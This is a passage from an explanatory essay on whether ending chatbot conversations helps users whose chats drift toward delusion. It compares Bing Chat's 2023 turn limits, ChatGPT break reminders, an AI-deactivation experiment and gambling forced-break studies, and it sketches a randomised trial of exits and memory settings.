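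Anthropic could probably answer most of these questions from its own records. In spring 2026 it let three outside institutions study Claude usage through a privacy-preserving analysis tool, and it hopes to expand the programme. A first study could count how many ended chats were followed by a new one within a minute, an hour and a day, and how many of those new chats returned to the old subject.

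But counting returns wouldn't show whether the exit had helped. If 90% of users came back within the hour, their new conversations might be much better, and the 10% who stayed away might have been about to stop anyway. Comparing ended chats with ordinary ones would be even worse, because the chats that trigger an exit are already the most troubled.

### Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft tried a much stricter exit in February 2023, while testing Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, with a limited group of users. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long conversations could confuse the model, so the service would end every conversation after five turns and clear the context. Users could then click a broom icon to start again, up to a total of 50 turns a day.

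Microsoft began to loosen both limits within a week.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Full-length conversations per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Five days later | 6 | 60 | 10 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | 12 |
| End of March | 20 | 200 | 10 |

The limit on each conversation was an exit, but users could return at once, up to about ten times a day. Only the daily limit restricted how much they could talk. Clearing the context prevented any conversation from building up hundreds of turns of drift, but in Lu and colleagues' experiments a single emotional message could move a model away from its usual character.

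Users disliked the change. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, which announced the first increase, acknowledged that many had asked for longer chats. A news report reproduced in TechYes' *Microsoft bing ai edge chatbot conversation limits* quotes Reddit commenters who called the chatbot "a shell of its former self" and complained that Microsoft had "lobotomized her". Some of them evidently missed a personality as well as a search tool. Microsoft soon added a turn counter so that users could see when a chat was about to end.

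Microsoft's reasons for raising the limits were about quality. Neowin (2023) reported that the executive Yusuf Mehdi cited steady engineering progress when the limit rose to ten turns. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) says the rise to 20 turns was meant to allow more productive conversations. By May, Microsoft (2023) was introducing chat history and persistent chats, so the product now kept conversations it would previously have discarded.

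Microsoft never published what users did after reaching the limit, but it did release some figures on conversation length. Before the cap, about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Shortly after the cap, a spokesperson told My TechDecisions that 90% of all sessions so far had fewer than 15. A user who discussed one subject across ten capped sessions would appear in these figures as ten short chats, so we can't tell from them whether anyone talked less. The history suggests that a limit this strict is hard to sustain commercially when it applies to everyone, including the majority who only wanted help with a search.

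### Break reminders and longer breaks

ChatGPT's break reminders interrupt people more gently. Users see the message "is this a good time for a break?" and must dismiss it to continue, according to Windows Report's *ChatGPT Will Now Ask You to Take Breaks in Long Conversations*. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August 2025 but has published no figures on how many people stop. In October it reported 65% to 80% fewer undesirable replies in sensitive conversations, but this measured the model's replies, not what users did after a reminder. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, includes quiet hours, as Mullick (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT safety features for teens*.

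*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) suggests a stronger version, pausing a companion chatbot after a set time or number of exchanges, but the study didn't test this. Laws in New York and California instead require reminders that the chatbot isn't human. Researchers quoted in the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* argue that no evidence supports the idea behind these laws, that such reminders reduce attachment. Reminders about time may work differently, but they also need testing.

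When OpenAI launched the reminders, it said it judges ChatGPT by return visits and not by time spent in a session, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). A reminder that turned one three-hour conversation into six half-hour ones would look good on that measure. Yet *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a survey of young adults, found that how often people turn to a chatbot may indicate dependence better than how long they stay. An exit has the same problem, because it shortens a chat but may not reduce how often the user returns.

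The best experiment on stopping tested a far longer break than a chatbot exit. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, so switching to a competitor was harder than it is after an exit. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

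So a break's effects can outlast it. But most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and Zhao and colleagues didn't measure delusions or the quality of the chatbot's replies. The 14-day group's general emotional state didn't improve significantly. Two weeks after the break, that group reported using AI less than the other group did, but among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the records showed no significant difference between the groups.

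Among people who finished the experiment, 19% of the 14-day group and 8% of the one-day group broke the ban by using an assistant, according to their own reports or their ChatGPT records. These were volunteers who stood to lose an $80 bonus. An upset, unpaid user who can open a new chat with one click will presumably return far more often.

### Forced breaks in online gambling

Gambling companies have tested short forced breaks on a much larger scale. The Norwegian state operator, Norsk Tipping, interrupts anyone who has gambled online for an hour without stopping. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment from spring 2020 that randomly varied the length of that break. Over five weeks, 21,129 players went through 156,989 breaks. Players couldn't avoid a break by opening another session on the site.

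The table covers the groups that saw a logout button but no extra information about their spending. The waits are counted from the end of the forced break.

| Forced break | Median wait before playing again | Wait in the slowest quarter of cases | Median time away in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | At least 3 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | At least 9.1 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
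| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | At least 39.9 minutes | 21.5 minutes |

After a 90-second break, half the players were gambling again within about 36 seconds of being allowed to. That supports the sceptics, since even this break is longer than the delay after a Claude exit. But the 15-minute break supports the other side, because players stayed away well beyond the required time, in a quarter of cases for at least another 40 minutes.

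Longer breaks didn't change how much people bet once they returned. Bets fell by about 20% in every group, probably because a calmer hour tends to follow an unusually intense one, with or without a break. Every group had some forced break, so the experiment can't show whether 90 seconds is better than no break.

In *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023) found the largest relative change among players who had rushed back before the experiment. With 15-minute breaks, these players' waits grew by 1,863%, but only from about ten seconds to about three minutes. Less hurried players' waits grew by 966%. Most of the effect disappeared when Norsk Tipping went back to 90-second breaks. Only players who had been through more than nine of the 15-minute breaks still waited significantly longer, by 60% to 66%.

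Players who clicked the logout button stayed away longest, and more players clicked it when the break was longer. Some of them had probably already decided to stop, but in the first analysis adding the button lengthened waits by 24%, so making it easy to leave seems to help a little. Anthropic could easily test putting a suggestion to finish for the night beside its button for starting a new chat.

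A forced stop could also make people keener to return. In a laboratory study of 141 students that both papers discuss, those who had an eight-minute break from simulated blackjack reported more craving than those who had a three-minute break or none. Hopfgartner and colleagues didn't ask the Norwegian players about craving, but they found no sign of it in the bets. An earlier study of Norwegian gamblers, which didn't assign breaks at random, found higher stakes after forced breaks, probably because heavier gamblers were more likely to trigger one. A company that compared its ended chats with other chats could easily blame the exit for differences between users that were there beforehand.

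### Self-exclusion and evasion

Sweden's self-exclusion register, Spelpaus, lets gamblers bar themselves from all licensed operators for one, three, six or twelve months, and operators have to check the register when someone logs in. Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, surveyed 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year. The register had been used by 135 of them, and 65 of those users, or 49%, had gambled anyway while excluded. In Håkansson and Widinghoff's *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (2020), a survey of more frequent online gamblers, 38% of those who had used the register had gambled while excluded.

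The 49% slightly overstates evasion, because the register doesn't cover some forms of gambling, such as lottery tickets from a grocery shop. The figure also counts one lapse in a year the same as gambling every night. The register may still have greatly reduced how much its users gambled, but the survey didn't measure that.

More worryingly, 89% of those who gambled while excluded had a moderate or serious gambling problem, compared with 69% of those who kept to the exclusion. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*, which uses records from a Swedish clinic, also links evading the register to other psychiatric conditions. Most patients who evaded it used foreign or unlicensed sites. If chatbot users behave in the same way, those who most need an exit will be the most likely to get around it.

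### Where the comparison with gambling fails

People can gamble or use a chatbot for hours on a phone at home, and a rival service is always available. The gambling studies are therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly people return and what happens when only one company imposes a limit.

Gambling breaks are a poor guide to what happens after a chatbot user returns. A slot machine has the same odds before and after a break, but a chatbot without memory may respond differently once it has lost the old transcript. This is the main reason a very short break might help a chatbot user more than a gambler. With memory on, much of that advantage could disappear, as the carry-over calculation suggested.

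An unwanted break from a slot machine does little harm, but a chatbot exit may cut someone off from the only place they have talked about wanting to die, which is why Anthropic makes an exception for people at imminent risk. People who join Spelpaus have also chosen to stop gambling, whereas a chatbot exit ends a conversation that the user may well want to continue.

### A trial that could settle the question

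A company could answer the question with a randomised trial of adults who had agreed in advance to take part. It would randomly switch memory on or off for each participant several weeks before testing any response to drift, so that those with memory on had time to build up real memories. When a participant's chat first showed clear drift, the company would randomly assign that person to an exit, a redirection or neither, and would keep to that assignment each time drift recurred. The two memory settings and three responses would give six groups. Researchers would then follow all of each person's chats for at least eight weeks.

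The exit and the redirection should include the same warning and the same suggestion to take a break or ask someone else. Otherwise, any benefit from the exit might be due only to its wording. Another group could get an exit with a 15-minute wait before any new chat, which would separate the effect of a pause from the effect of losing the context.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Time until the next chat, its subject, and whether the user opened a new chat, edited a message or pasted old text | Shows how often people return and by which route |
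| Drift in the first reply of the next chat | Measures carry-over directly |
| Drift and total time across all chats each week | Shows whether the problem shrank or only moved to another chat |
| Use of other chatbots, from surveys or an optional browser extension | Detects people who left for a competitor |
| Strength of the false belief, sleep, loneliness and contact with other people, from regular interviews | Measures the person and not just the text |
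| Distress after the exit, self-harm and emergency care | Detects harm from cutting people off |
| Lost work and mistaken exits | Shows the cost to everyone else |

Researchers would have to compare people by the group they were first assigned to, including those who never came back. If they studied only the new chats that followed an exit, they would leave out the people for whom the exit worked best and anyone who left in anger.

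The trial would have to be large. Suppose that after four weeks 20% of people in the comparison group still have chats that endorse a delusion, and an exit cuts this to 15%. Detecting that difference with the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect and 5% risk of a false alarm takes about 900 people per group. Finding out whether memory cancels the benefit takes about 1,900 per group, or 11,400 in all. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users are highly attached, so a service would need 7.6 million weekly users to have that many, and more to recruit them, since only some would agree to take part. A large company could do this, but a university would need help.

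For ethical reasons, the trial should exclude minors and anyone in acute danger, and any participant who becomes suicidal should leave the trial and get the best available response, whatever their group. The "neither" group is the hardest to justify, because the company would watch drift happen and do nothing extra about it. That is defensible only while nobody knows whether exits help, and only if the ordinary safeguards stay on and an independent board can stop the trial early. If the board objected to that group, the researchers could drop it and compare exits with redirection, which is the choice companies face.

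Researchers would also need consent to analyse every chat, including ones about health or other people, and someone in the middle of a delusion may not be able to give it. Asking everyone months ahead would help, as it does with trusted contacts. But people who already think a company is trying to silence their chatbot would mostly refuse, so researchers would learn least about some of the users the trial was meant to help.
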